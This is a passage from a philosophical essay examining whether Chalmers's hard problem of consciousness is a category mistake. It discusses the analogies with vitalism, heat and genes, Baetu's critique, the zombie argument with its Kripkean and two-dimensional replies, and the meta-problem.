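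The comparison is still popular. Pigliucci's July 2026 essay in Figs in Winter is subtitled "What consciousness and vital force have in common and why it matters".

Chalmers replied that real vitalists did not reason like this, and that it was "no accident" that Dennett had to invent one who did. He said they wanted to know how a merely physical system could adapt, reproduce and organise itself. They did not ask why these activities were accompanied by life, because nothing else about life needed explaining, apart from consciousness.

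Vitalists' writings tend to support Chalmers. Vitalists typically held that physics and chemistry could not account for what organisms do, and that some special principle was responsible. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, believed that living creatures could move as they wanted by applying forces directly to particles inside their own bodies. His evidence was that each of us is conscious of moving at will, which suggests that consciousness was part of what puzzled him about life. The eighteenth-century physicians of Montpellier, whom historians also call vitalists, even thought that arrangements of living matter could explain the higher functions.

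There is some evidence on the other side. In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Patricia Churchland (1996) recalls a high-school biology teacher who asked how "life itself" could emerge from bits of protein, fat and sugar. He sounds more like Dennett's vitalist, though he may only have meant that he couldn't see how such materials could do what organisms do. In *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, Garrett (2006) argues against Chalmers that the analogy with vitalism has merit.

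If Chalmers is right about the history, though, the analogy is much weaker. Historical vitalists made a factual error about what mechanisms can do, and biologists had to do a great deal of research to show it. Their example is a good reason to be cautious about claiming that neuroscience will never explain something, but it doesn't show that the claim is a conceptual mistake. Dennett's imaginary vitalist does make a conceptual mistake, but if hardly anyone ever made it, he is not a historical precedent. Dennett could answer that life seems to us to consist only of functions because biologists have explained those functions, and that experience may one day seem the same way. That is possible, but it is a prediction that has yet to be confirmed.

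### Heat and light

Patricia Churchland prefers the example of heat, and credits the point to Francis Crick. Someone might claim to imagine a world where the molecules of a gas move very fast but the gas does not get hot. Nobody would treat this as evidence against the finding that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules. She gives no more weight to the claim that one can imagine all the brain's functions without experience.

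In an earlier paper, *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, Churchland (1995) gives a real example of a mistake about what heat is. A Betty Crocker microwave cookbook explains that microwaves make the water molecules in food move faster, that the molecules then rub together, and that the friction causes heat. The faster motion is already the heat, but the cookbook treats heat as something else that the motion causes. Churchland says physicists identify heat with molecular motion because this lets them explain combustion, conduction and the warmth of the sun much more simply.

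The cookbook illustrates well what critics of the hard problem think has gone wrong, but it fits the type-B view better than the type-A view. This is because its writers understood the word "heat" as well as anyone, but didn't know some physics that scientists had needed evidence to establish.

Churchland distrusts accusations of "category error" because philosophers used them against her. They said it was absurd to speak of a brain feeling pain, since "mental" and "physical" mean such different things. She replied that meanings change as scientists make discoveries, and that it once sounded funny to say that the Earth moves. By the same reasoning, physicalists can't dismiss Chalmers's question just by calling it a category mistake.

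Chalmers answers the analogy by listing what there is to explain about heat. It expands metals, starts fires, passes from one substance to another and feels hot. The motion of molecules explains all of these except the feeling, which is why the explanation can seem incomplete. Physicists could reasonably leave the feeling to a theory of consciousness, but a theory of consciousness has to explain it.

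Paul Churchland, Patricia's husband and also a philosopher, had already answered a similar point in 1994, when he reviewed a book by Searle for the London Review of Books. He more or less accepted that the physics of heat doesn't explain our sensations of heat, but he replied that it also doesn't explain the effects of heat on the gross national product of Peru or on the cholesterol in bluebird eggs. Explaining those effects takes further theory, and nobody concludes that they aren't physical. Explaining the sensations, he argued, takes a theory of the brain, which scientists had only begun to construct. A reader, William Dowling, wrote in to object that physics can adequately explain a sunset or a cold glass of water, but that his consciousness of them would still need explaining.

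Churchland is right that little follows from the fact that physicists set sensations aside. His examples help less to show what would explain sensations. Economists know what sort of theory would explain Peru's output, because output consists of people making and selling things. But Dowling doubted that any physical theory was the right sort to explain his consciousness of a sunset.

In *The Rediscovery of Light* (1996), Paul Churchland imagined people arguing that physics could never explain "luminescence". Chalmers summarizes their three arguments as appeals to the visibility of light, to a blind version of Mary who has never experienced seeing, and to a universe physically like ours in which everything is dark. He points out that all three get their appeal from experience. Even the dark universe makes sense only as one that has the same electromagnetic waves but where nobody sees anything.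 If "luminescence" means something apart from experience, he adds, there was never any reason to believe in it.

This is Chalmers's best reply to the analogies, because it explains both why the arguments about light are tempting and why they fail. It also fits the history Goff tells. Once Galileo said that colours "reside only in the consciousness" (quoted in *Philosophy and Color*), physicists could explain light without explaining how red looks.

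Byrne (2006), in *Color and the mind-body problem*, denies that there is a hard problem of consciousness. He says that if anything is hard, it is reconciling the manifest image (the world as it ordinarily appears to us) with the scientific image (the world as scientists describe it). On this view, one might say that physics seems to leave out a tomato's redness, not anyone's experience of it, so there would still be a puzzle, but it would be about the tomato.

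Dennett made two more comparisons. In the first, an imaginary neuroscientist called Crock says he has explained vision but not "perception", by which he means the analysis and understanding of what the eyes take in. Brain scientists once made this mistake, treating vision as if the brain first had to deliver a picture to an inner screen and only then begin to make sense of it. The analysis starts in the retina, and when researchers have explained all its stages, there is no separate process of perception left to explain. In the second comparison, someone who finds cuteness hard to explain proposes adding it to physics alongside mass and charge. Chalmers gives much the same answer to both. He says that beyond the workings of the visual system, or the shape and behaviour of cute people, the only thing left to explain is experience (and, for cuteness, our judgements).

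Crock's mistake deserves more attention than Chalmers gives it, since it shows how researchers can create a problem by dividing up a task badly. But what Crock had left over was a task, which many parts of the visual system turned out to share. Dennett thinks the same is true of the qualities of experience. To establish this, he would need to show that having an experience is also a task.

Chalmers also has a general reason for expecting the analogies to fail. He argues that we observe things outside us only through their structure and what they do, so we never have grounds for believing there is anything more to them. Our own experience is the one case where we have access to something more. If so, the lack of a precedent for the hard problem is not suspicious. Illusionists such as Frankish would reject this reason because they think introspection gives us only representations of our own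 states, and these representations may be wrong.

### Taking "arises from" out of the question

Tom Clark, who thinks experience is identical to certain functions, objected to Chalmers's phrase "arises from." He said people find a gap between experience and brain processes only because they assume from the start that these are two things, and anyone who asks how experience "arises from" the processing has already assumed this. The complaint is fair, because we normally use "arises from" for two different things, as when smoke arises from a fire.

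Chalmers replied that he could just as well ask, "Why are certain physical systems conscious?" This question asks why some physical systems have a certain property, without implying that the property is non-physical. Chalmers says the question requires only that the concept of consciousness differ from the concept of any function, which Clark accepts. Clark even allows that the functions could turn out not to be accompanied by experience.

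The new wording also avoids several other versions of the charge. It drops the expressions that Walinga and Hacker objected to. (Chalmers offered a second rewording that keeps "something it is like", but he doesn't need it.) The question also doesn't list mental processes beside physical ones, which was Ryle's complaint, or call for an explanation that supplies an experience, which was Pigliucci's.

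One version of the charge remains. Ryle's visitor to Oxford could reasonably ask, "Why do certain groups of colleges make up a university?" The answer is that the colleges are organised in a certain way, and the visitor goes wrong only if he understands this and then asks again. A type-A physicalist can say that Chalmers, too, asks a good question about physical systems, but would be making the same mistake if he repeated it after a completed neuroscience had answered it by explaining attention, memory and report. Whether repeating it is a mistake depends on what "conscious" means, and removing "arises from" from the question doesn't settle that.

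### Triangles, genes and brains

Clear category mistakes sound odd in a distinctive way, and Magidor's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still sound odd when negated. The table tests for both features in Chalmers's question and in two questions people compare with it.

| | "What colour is a triangle?" | "You explained DNA, but why is it a gene?" | "Why are certain physical systems conscious?" |
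|---|---|---|---|
| Typical statement behind it | "Triangles are green" | "This stretch of DNA is a gene" | "This patient is conscious" |
| Does the statement sound odd? | Yes | No | No |
| Does its denial sound odd? | Yes | No | No |
| When does the question go wrong? | As soon as someone asks it | When someone has already explained what the DNA does | Type A: once the functions are explained. Chalmers: never |

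By these tests, Chalmers's question differs from the one about triangles. Doctors say every day that a patient is or isn't conscious, and everyone understands them. Hacker would object to "This brain is conscious", though, and many people would object to "This electron is conscious". But panpsychists deliberately say something close to the second, and their critics usually argue that it is false. Pigliucci can use the triangle comparison against people who want an explanation to be an experience, but hardly against the question of why there is experience, since he assigns that question to evolutionary biologists.

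The comparison with the gene fits better, but it involves a different kind of mistake, because "This stretch of DNA is a gene" makes sense. The person who asks why it is a gene has failed to notice that someone has just told him. The type-A physicalist argues that Chalmers makes the same mistake.

1. If being conscious just means performing certain functions, then someone who knows how a brain performs them, and knows what "conscious" means, has no further question to ask about why it is conscious.
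2. Being conscious just means performing certain functions, such as discrimination, integration and report.
3. So someone who knows how a brain performs these functions, and still asks why it is conscious, is making a conceptual mistake.

Chalmers can accept line 1, which only generalises what he says about genes. He has to assume that line 2 is false, while the type-A physicalist has to assume that it is true. For the question to be a conceptual mistake, line 2 must also be true because of what "conscious" means. If scientists had to discover that consciousness consists of these functions, people who hadn't heard of the discovery would be uninformed, but there would be nothing wrong with their question.

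The history of the word "gene" gives Chalmers some support. Churchland (2026), in *Introduction to Issue of Principia on Neurophilosophy*, recalls that the botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced it in 1909 for something he regarded as an abstraction. In 1926 he was still unsure whether genes were real, and described them as of unknown nature "but with familiar effects". Biologists thought of the gene as whatever produced certain effects well before they knew what it was made of, so once they found what produced those effects, they had found the gene. We don't seem to get the concept of a toothache this way, because people who have one know what it is like, whatever they believe about its effects.

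Churchland draws a different lesson from the history of science, that ideas can go from "nutty" to obvious. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another at a distance with nothing in between, but physicists got used to the idea. Line 2 might become obvious in the same way. But if that took another century of neuroscience, it would suggest either that scientists had discovered something or that the word had changed its meaning. Either way, Chalmers would not have been misusing the word in 1995.

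In 1996 Churchland also questioned whether the class of experiences is defined well enough to support a separate problem. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that we know where our limbs are without feeling anything, while Churchland thinks that her fingers feel different when she clenches them. It is also unclear whether knowing which way is up comes with a feeling. Chalmers replied that doubtful cases shouldn't make us overlook the clear ones, and Churchland agrees that the pain of a brick falling on a bare foot is a clear case. We can still ask why the clear cases are experienced, just as we can ask why some men are bald even though "bald" has doubtful cases too.

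### Baetu's test of the criteria

In *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems* (2023), the philosopher of science Tudor Baetu examined three criteria for distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, taken from a book Chalmers published in 2010. He evaluated them as one would a medical test, asking whether each criterion picks out consciousness and whether it excludes the things that scientists have already explained by finding a mechanism. He concluded that none of them does both.

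By the first criterion, consciousness is hard to explain because it cannot be defined by a function. Baetu's counterexample is the redness of sunburn. Ultraviolet light inflames the skin, more blood flows to it, and it turns red. The redness itself very probably has no effect on anything in the body, so it has no function in Chalmers's sense, but scientists can explain it completely. Something can therefore lack a function and still be explained by a mechanism.

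This is a good objection to the short version of Chalmers's view, that the hard problem is hard because it isn't about functions. The longer version also concerns structure. Red skin contains more blood and reflects light differently, which are facts about structure and dynamics. Chalmers can therefore agree that a mechanism explains the redness, but he has to rely on his argument that experience is more than structure.

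Baetu also doubts that anyone has shown consciousness to lack a function. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. They do surprisingly well when an experimenter makes them guess what is there, but they bump into things when left to themselves. Some researchers infer that people need conscious sight to act on their own initiative. But the damage might remove the experience and the ability separately, so Baetu considers the evidence inconclusive. Chalmers can accept this, since he never denied that experience may have a role.

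The second criterion is that we can sensibly ask why the brain's functions are accompanied by experience, whereas someone who asks how DNA is a gene is confused. Baetu objects that biologists don't define genes as Chalmers does. Chalmers's definition would cover the RNA that a mother passes on in the egg, and someone who understands how chromosomes carry hereditary information may not understand how this RNA does. Baetu also accuses Chalmers of a category mistake for comparing a phenomenon, consciousness, with a concept, the gene. Chalmers can easily answer these objections, because he needs only a single thing that performs a single function, and he could talk about the phenomenon of inheritance instead of the concept of a gene.

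Baetu is more persuasive about the word "accompanied". In the 1960s, immunologists could explain some of the biological activity found with sunburn, such as protein synthesis, but not why it was accompanied by sunburn. Later research on inflammation answered that question, so Chalmers's question could be sensible and still have an ordinary mechanistic answer. But the example also counts against calling his question a mistake, because the immunologists' question had the same form and was sensible.

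The third criterion concerns data. Chalmers says that what we learn by having experiences is not about how any system functions. Baetu compares patients' ratings of pain, from 0 to 10, with clinicians' ratings of inflamed skin, on a four-point scale that goes up to violet. Both patients and clinicians go by how things feel or look to them. People find out only by comparing ratings that those for skin agree with one another and with instruments, while those for pain often don't. Baetu infers that nobody can tell in advance which experiences carry information about objective functioning. He is probably right, but a clinician can learn about a patient's skin from her experience of red without learning why she has experiences.

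Baetu concludes that our intuitions about what mechanisms can explain are unreliable, and the sunburn example gives some reason to distrust them. He does not claim to have shown that a mechanism can explain consciousness.

### Who has to prove what?

Chalmers asks type-A physicalists for a non-circular argument that functions are all there is to explain. Among the commentators on his article, he found only Dennett willing to make this claim outright, and Dennett defended it in about a paragraph. When Dennett examines his own consciousness, he finds delight, dismay, sinking feelings of foreboding, and an ability to be moved to tears by the memory of someone's death, among other things. He says these are all functions or dispositions to perform them. He thinks that without them, nothing would be left except "a weird conviction (in some people)" that there is something more.

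Chalmers answers that a feeling of foreboding is not obviously just a function, so Dennett is assuming what he needs to prove. He also uses a comparison suggested by the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. A colour has hue, saturation and brightness. Without the hue, perhaps nothing worth calling an experience of colour would remain, but that doesn't mean colour is nothing but hue. Experience might likewise depend on functions without consisting of them, and this possibility defeats the argument as Dennett stated it.

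Dennett demands an argument from Chalmers in return. He objects that physicists had independent evidence for mass and charge, and even vitalists had reproduction and metabolism to explain, but Chalmers supports his belief in experience only by pointing to experience. Chalmers replies that our evidence for space and time is also entirely spatial and temporal. He concedes that his own arguments take experience for granted, but he still puts the burden of proof on Dennett. He says that most people in informal surveys think something more than functions needs explaining, "even at Tufts", where Dennett taught. Dennett himself had called his position radical and counterintuitive.

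Dennett did not want to argue on these terms. According to Prospect, he wrote in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* that his "refusal to play ball with my colleagues is deliberate". *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (Dennett, 2018) proposed replacing Chalmers's question with the question of what happens next once something has reached consciousness. Dennett expected research on this to dissolve the hard problem. If it does, type-A physicalists will have the argument that Chalmers asked for, but Dennett's expectation does not itself supply that argument.

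Some of Dennett's allies say that Chalmers lacks an argument. Schier and Glenn Carruthers (2017), in their *Introduction* to an issue of the journal *Topoi*, claim that nobody has shown, without begging the question, that consciousness is uniquely hard. They blame the stalemate partly on other materialists, who are drawn to the intuitions behind dualism and try to accommodate them when they should reject them. They conclude that we have no reason to believe in the hard problem and should ignore it.

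They may be right that there is no such argument, and Chalmers's concession supports them. But by "uniquely hard" they mean that the structure and function of mental states could never explain consciousness, and someone can doubt this and still understand Chalmers's question. Chalmers has to defend his claim that no account of functions will answer the question, but if he fails to prove it, his critics still have to defend their claim that the question makes no sense.

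If the surveys show that most people find the question sensible, that is some evidence that it is, because we recognise category mistakes by how they strike people who know the language. It is much weaker evidence that explaining functions can't answer the question, since most people have no idea what a complete theory of the brain would look like.

Chalmers thinks the most sophisticated arguments for type-A physicalism, such as those of the philosophers Sydney Shoemaker and Stephen White, rest on problems with the alternatives. If experience is something more than functions, it is hard to say how it fits into the physical world or how we know about it. Chalmers takes these difficulties seriously, but says that denying the problem because of them looks like "solution by decree". That is a little harsh, because philosophers often choose a theory by comparing its difficulties with those of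 its rivals. But if line 2 is supported by such a comparison, someone who had not yet made it could keep asking why brains are conscious without misunderstanding the word "conscious".

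## What the conceivability of zombies shows

Type-A physicalists hold that anything that performs all the functions of a conscious person is thereby conscious. Chalmers's best-known reason for disagreeing is that we can conceive of a zombie, which is a physical duplicate of a person but has no experience. If Anna has a toothache, her zombie twin has the same damaged tooth and nerve signals. The twin winces and calls the dentist but feels no pain.

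The idea of zombies is older than Chalmers's use of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" in 1970 whose brain states matched ours but who felt no pain and saw no colours. Robert Kirk used zombies as a counterexample to physicalism in 1974, though he now thinks they are inconceivable. Few if any philosophers believe that zombies exist, but philosophers disagree about whether zombies could have existed and what would follow if they could.

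### The argument and its two conclusions

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers states the argument using P for the complete truth about the world's microphysics and Q for a truth about someone's experience, such as that Anna has a toothache.

1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P without Q is possible, physicalism is false.
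4. So physicalism is false.

"Conceivable" means, roughly, that nobody could rule the description out by reasoning alone. Chalmers claims that zombies are "possible" only in the sense that there could have been a world with the same physics and no experience. He thinks the actual laws of nature guarantee that a physical duplicate of Anna would feel pain, so he doesn't expect anyone to meet a zombie. Kripke illustrated what is at stake by imagining God creating the physical universe. Physicalists have to say that once God has fixed all the physical facts, he has no more work to do to make toothaches hurt. If zombies are possible, he does have more work to do, which is why few philosophers dispute line 3.

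The argument also requires Q to be true, and illusionists such as Frankish deny Q when it is about phenomenal properties. Chalmers points out that a duplicate of Anna who briefly saw a slightly different shade in the background of her visual field would be enough for the argument, so it does not require a complete zombie.

Line 1 by itself yields an explanatory gap. If P without Q is conceivable, nobody could work out from physics alone that Anna is in pain. Lines 2 and 3 turn this gap into a conclusion about what exists. Levine accepts the gap but does not draw that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling the conceivability of zombies "the principal manifestation of the explanatory gap", and he thinks the gap would remain even if zombies were impossible.

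The hard problem depends only on the gap: if we cannot deduce from a full account of Anna's brain that she has experiences, we can ask why she has them. In 1997 Chalmers stated the problem without mentioning zombies, and said that type-B physicalists accept it too. An objection to line 2 may therefore save physicalism, but only an objection to line 1 threatens the hard problem.

### Dennett on careless imagining

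In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995), Dennett objected to line 1, arguing that philosophers who claim to conceive of zombies "invariably underestimate the task of conception" and end up imagining something else. Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger, for example, had called it highly unlikely that zombies would develop words for mental states. But zombies behave exactly as we do, so they are just as likely to develop such words. Dennett also warned against supposing that zombies would pull their hands off hot stoves but would not be upset by the memory of being burnt, a similar mistake that he had tried out on his students.

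To prevent such lapses, Dennett introduced the "zimbo", a zombie that monitors its own internal states. Anna's twin would have to be a zimbo. She would keep track of her reactions to the damaged tooth, dwell on how awful it was and wonder why pain has to hurt. Dennett thinks that once we have imagined all of this, no experience is left to take away. He compares believers in zombies to someone who imagines removing a person's health while leaving every bodily function intact. Someone who imagined this might then ask what health is for, since an unhealthy person could in principle climb Mount Everest just as well.

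Dennett is right that many descriptions of zombies are careless, but a careful defender can include everything he mentions and still ask whether the twin feels anything. The comparison with health does not settle that question. Health consists of the body's working properly, so it is contradictory to remove health and leave all the workings in place. Removing experience would be contradictory in the same way only if experience also consisted of such workings, and Dennett needs to show that it does.

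Chalmers has tried to support line 1 with another thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tiny people disable someone's brain and do its work themselves, each using a mobile phone to pass on the signals of one neuron. Chalmers claims only that it is an open question whether this system would have experience. If so, it is hard to see why the question would not also be open for a brain with working neurons.

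A functionalist will answer that the system would have experience, and that we doubt it only because we picture the phones and overlook their organisation. The example therefore won't persuade Dennett. But it does show, contrary to his complaint, that line 1 doesn't depend on imagining zombies that behave less intelligently than people.

### Squaring the circle

In his July 2026 essay in Figs in Winter, Pigliucci calls conceivability "extraordinarily weak evidence for possibility". For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and a straightedge, until Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible. Any length they could construct this way from a line of length 1 is a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. To match the area of a circle of radius 1, a square would need sides of length √π.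 Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any such equation, so √π isn't either.

Chalmers replies by distinguishing two kinds of conceivability. A description is prima facie conceivable for someone who cannot at first rule it out by reasoning. It is ideally conceivable if nobody could rule it out, however long and well they reasoned. Squaring the circle was only prima facie conceivable, because Lindemann ruled it out by reasoning alone. Chalmers holds that only ideal conceivability guarantees possibility.

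This answers Pigliucci's example, but it also makes line 1 a much stronger claim, because Chalmers now has to say that no reasoner, however good, could find a contradiction in the description of a zombie. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a weaker standard of conceivability makes it easier to accept that zombies are conceivable but harder to infer that they are possible.

Some critics say that limited creatures like us could never know this. Chalmers replies that we know such things in other cases. For instance, we can be sure that even an ideal reasoner would need evidence to know that there is a table in this room. For zombies, he relies on his 1995 argument from structure and dynamics. A contradiction in the idea of a zombie would require a link between physical concepts and the concept of experience. He thinks such a link is remotely plausible only if the concept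 of experience is a concept of some function, which he denies.

The case for zombies is stronger than the circle-squarers' case was, because they had no comparable argument that an impossibility proof could never be found. But its strength comes from the 1995 argument. Picturing a zombie adds little, since Anna and her zombie twin look the same from outside and have the same brain processes. Some critics infer that we cannot positively imagine a zombie. Chalmers replies that we can imagine the absence of experience, just as we can imagine a world without angels. That seems fair, but adding "without experience" to a picture of Anna's brain does not rule out a hidden contradiction.

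### Water that is not H2O

Type-B physicalists usually accept line 1, even on the ideal reading, and reject line 2. They rely on Kripke's discovery that some necessary truths can be known only through observation. His argument about water runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that water is H2O, so it is conceivable that water is not H2O.
2. "Water" is our name for the stuff in our own lakes and rivers, which is in fact H2O.
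3. If another planet's lakes contained a clear, drinkable liquid with a different composition, XYZ, that liquid would only resemble water.
4. So there is no possible situation in which water is not H2O.

Something can therefore be conceivable but impossible, even when better reasoning would not reveal that it is impossible. Type-B physicalists say the same about Anna's brain processes occurring without her pain.

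Chalmers's reply uses two-dimensional semantics, but its basic point can be explained without the technical vocabulary, as Speaks (2018) notes in *The two-dimensionalist argument against type B materialism*. We can think about an imagined world, such as one whose lakes contain XYZ instead of H2O, in two ways. We can suppose that it turns out to be our own. If chemists announced tomorrow that our lakes had contained XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is not H2O. Or we can treat it as a way things might have been, while remembering that our lakes contain H2O. We would then say that this other world has no water, only something like it.

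Chalmers concludes that people who conceive of water without H2O are conceiving of a real possibility, a world with XYZ in its lakes. They go wrong only if they describe it as a world where water is not H2O. He thinks Kripke's other examples work the same way. Someone who conceives that heat is not molecular motion is thinking of a world where something else causes the sensation of heat. He therefore replaces line 2 with the claim that if a description is ideally conceivable, there is a possible world that it would correctly describe if that world turned out to be ours.

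By this principle, there is a possible world that we would describe as "P without Q" if it turned out to be ours. A physicalist can still hope that this description is wrong, as it was with water. The table compares the three relevant cases.

| Sentence | Imagined world | True if this world turns out to be ours? | True of it as an alternative to ours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water is not H2O" | The lakes contain XYZ | Yes | No |
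| "Nobody is in pain" | Nobody feels anything | Yes | Yes |
| "Matter has mass" | Some other property does what mass does | Yes | No, on the view Chalmers favours |

Kripke observed that a liquid can look like water without being water, but a state that feels like pain is pain. So if we would call a possible world painless if it turned out to be the actual world, that world really is painless.

The example of mass gives the physicalist a possible reply. Physicists identify mass by what it does, and in another world a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might do the same things. If the zombie world contains schmass, it copies the structure of our physics but not what our matter is in itself, so Anna's twin there is not an exact physical duplicate. A physicalist could then say that every exact duplicate of Anna feels pain. But this would be true only if what matter is in itself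 helped to account for her pain, which is the view called Russellian monism. Chalmers's final conclusion is therefore that physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Panpsychists who follow Russell can accept that zombies are conceivable and that whatever is conceivable is possible. In their view, the possible zombies share our structure but lack the inner nature of our matter.

Other type-B physicalists have to say that no possible world matches the description of a zombie in either way, even though nobody could find a contradiction in the description by reasoning. Chalmers calls this a "strong necessity" and argues that none of Kripke's examples is a precedent for it. He compares it to the claim that God exists necessarily although nobody could establish this by reasoning. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin suggest that zombies seem possible, though they are not, because we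 conceive of physical processes with one mental faculty and of experiences with another, so the two would seem separable even if they were identical. Chalmers answers that we also conceive of colours and shapes by different mental processes, yet nobody infers that red squares are impossible. This is a good reply, because Hill and McLaughlin explain why we can conceive of zombies but not why they would be impossible.

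However, Chalmers's principle can also be used against him. Frankish describes "anti-zombies", physical duplicates of us whom the physical facts alone make conscious, and they seem conceivable too. If they are therefore possible, the physical facts are sufficient for experience, and zombies are impossible. Chalmers denies that anti-zombies are ideally conceivable, but he concedes that the difficulty of imagining experience as a physical process is not obvious enough to serve as a premise against physicalism. To maintain his denial, he has to hold that pure reasoning could refute ordinary type-B physicalism, which anyone persuaded by Papineau's causal argument for physicalism has a reason to doubt. A type-B physicalist can therefore reasonably reject line 2, although Kripke's examples do not refute it.

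### Would a zombie be just as convinced?

Rovelli raises a different objection in his *Noema* essay. When he introspects, physical processes in his brain convince him that he is conscious. The same processes would convince his zombie twin, who would be wrong. Rovelli asks how he could then trust his own conviction that he has a non-physical experience, and calls the argument "self-defeating". He adds that only people who already believe in something non-physical can tell zombies from ordinary people. That charge does not apply to line 1, since many type-B physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that anything is non-physical.

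Chalmers had discussed a similar difficulty in 1996 as "the paradox of phenomenal judgment". Zombies talk about experience just as we do, and physical processes explain what they say. The same processes seem to explain what Anna says about her toothache, without any mention of the pain. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) considers an argument he adapts from Sydney Shoemaker. Applied to Anna, it runs as follows.

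1. If zombies are possible, Anna's twin has the same beliefs about experience as Anna, and the same brain processes produce them.
2. The twin's beliefs are false and unjustified.
3. If two beings have the same beliefs, produced in the same way, and one being's beliefs are unjustified, so are the other's.
4. So if zombies are possible, Anna is not justified in believing that her tooth hurts.

In 1996 Chalmers rejected line 3 of this argument. He held that the pain itself justifies Anna's belief, because having an experience makes her directly acquainted with it. Her twin has the same brain processes but no pain, so she lacks this evidence. In 2003 he described his earlier discussion as "at best suboptimal" and preferred to reject line 1. When Anna attends to her pain and thinks that it feels like *this*, the pain is part of her thought, much as it is on Balog's account of phenomenal concepts.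 The twin has no pain, so her thought is empty and she doesn't share Anna's belief, even though she uses the same words. Chalmers answers the objection that pain can't give Anna any knowledge if it has no effects by arguing that being part of a belief is an even closer connection than causing it.

Balog's 1999 objection is similar to Rovelli's. She imagined zombie philosophers using the zombie argument in their own world, where physicalism is true. They would reach a false conclusion, so she inferred that something must be wrong with the argument. Chalmers replies that the argument tacitly assumes that someone is conscious, which is true in our world but false in theirs.

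These replies show that believing zombies are possible is not self-defeating. Anna's evidence can be better than her twin's even if they describe it in the same words. Similarly, a dreamer may be convinced that he is awake, but this gives people who are awake little reason to doubt that they are. The replies won't persuade someone who doubts that Anna has the kind of experience her twin is supposed to lack, because Chalmers has to take that experience for granted and the twin would give the same replies.

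The replies also justify Anna's belief without explaining why she says that her tooth hurts. If the pain has no effects, her words have purely physical causes, and critics have built debunking arguments on this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk argues that we could not even be in touch with an experience that had no effects. He reasons that attending to an experience, comparing it with another and remembering it all require processing, in which changes cause further changes, and that an experience without effects could not take part in this processing.

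Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *There is No Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment*, defends the view that experience has no physical effects. She thinks the view seems paradoxical only if we combine dualism about experience with a physicalist conception of the person who has it. If Anna's judgements are partly made up of her experiences, her judging involves more than the processing in her brain. This is a possible answer to Kirk, but the pain still plays no role in causing what Anna says.

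### What a category-mistake theorist has to deny

Anyone who calls it a conceptual mistake to ask why brain functions come with experience has to deny that zombies are conceivable. If the description of a zombie is coherent, we can sensibly ask why it does not fit Anna, which is Chalmers's question. Chalmers says in *The Conscious Mind* that type-A theorists, among whom he lists Ryle and Dennett, must hold that a physical duplicate without our sort of experience is inconceivable.

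This limits which objections a category-mistake theorist can use. The example of water shows at most that something conceivable can be impossible. A critic who relies on it while granting that zombies are conceivable has adopted the type-B view, on which Chalmers's question makes sense. Pigliucci has the same problem, since he grants that we can conceive of zombies and objects only that this is weak evidence that they are possible. He could instead use the example of squaring the circle to suggest that zombies merely seem conceivable. But Lindemann proved that squaring the circle is impossible, and nobody has produced the corresponding proof about zombies, which would derive Anna's pain from the physical facts and the meanings of the words. Only Pigliucci's separate complaint, about people who expect an explanation to supply an experience, is compatible with the conceivability of zombies.

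Chalmers describes his disagreement with type-A theorists as a "brute clash of intuitions" that argument can clarify but not resolve. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, only 16% of philosophers said that zombies are inconceivable, about half the share who denied that there is a hard problem. Some of the others who denied the hard problem may be illusionists, who can consistently grant that zombies are conceivable because they reject Q. Some may be among the 23% who gave another answer about zombies. Philosophers who say that Chalmers's question makes no sense cannot grant that zombies are conceivable on the illusionists' grounds.

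## Why people think there is a hard problem

Ryle's visitor stops looking for the University once someone explains how the colleges are related to it. People who ask why brain processes come with experience have heard many explanations of how the two are related, and most still ask. If they are making a mistake, someone should be able to say why they make it and why correcting them has so little effect.

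In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) discusses the problem of explaining why people say and believe that there is a hard problem, which he calls the meta-problem. People have what he calls "problem intuitions", which are dispositions to judge, for example, that no account of the brain could explain a toothache, that a toothache isn't physical, that Mary learns something when she sees red, or that there could be zombies. Making and reporting such judgements are things people do, so Chalmers counts the meta-problem among the easy problems. He wants a solution that describes, without mentioning experience, how the judgements arise, since otherwise we would have to solve the hard problem first.

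Chalmers thinks everyone needs a solution to the meta-problem, the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. This includes those who believe, as he does, that experience is real. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) defends the illusionist view that once the meta-problem is solved, there is nothing further to solve.

### Where the puzzlement might come from

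Thomas Hobbes suggested in 1655 that metaphysicians infer that thinking needs no body because they can consider thinking without considering the body. In 1968 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong compared this kind of inference to the illusion of the headless woman, in which a sheet covers a woman's head and people who merely fail to see a head come to see her as headless. Likewise, when we introspect, we do not notice that a toothache is a brain process, and it comes to seem that it is not one.

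Chalmers replies that people don't usually infer that something is absent because they don't perceive it. If someone's head is hidden behind another person's, we don't think she is headless, and someone who doesn't know how a computer works doesn't think it runs on something non-physical. Beliefs are the best counterexample. Anna can tell immediately that she believes Paris is in France, without noticing any neurons, yet hardly anyone finds this belief as mysterious as her toothache, so an explanation that applies equally well to both must leave something out.

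Chalmers finds a comparison with colour more promising. The visual system has to keep track of which surfaces are alike, but it has no access to their physical properties. It can do this efficiently by representing surfaces as having simple qualities that vary from red to green, from blue to yellow and in brightness. These qualities will seem irreducible to anything physical, even if no surface has them. Pereboom and others suggest that we represent our sensory states in the same way when we introspect. Beliefs would be less puzzling because we represent them by their contents, such as that the cat is on the mat, and need no new qualities for them.

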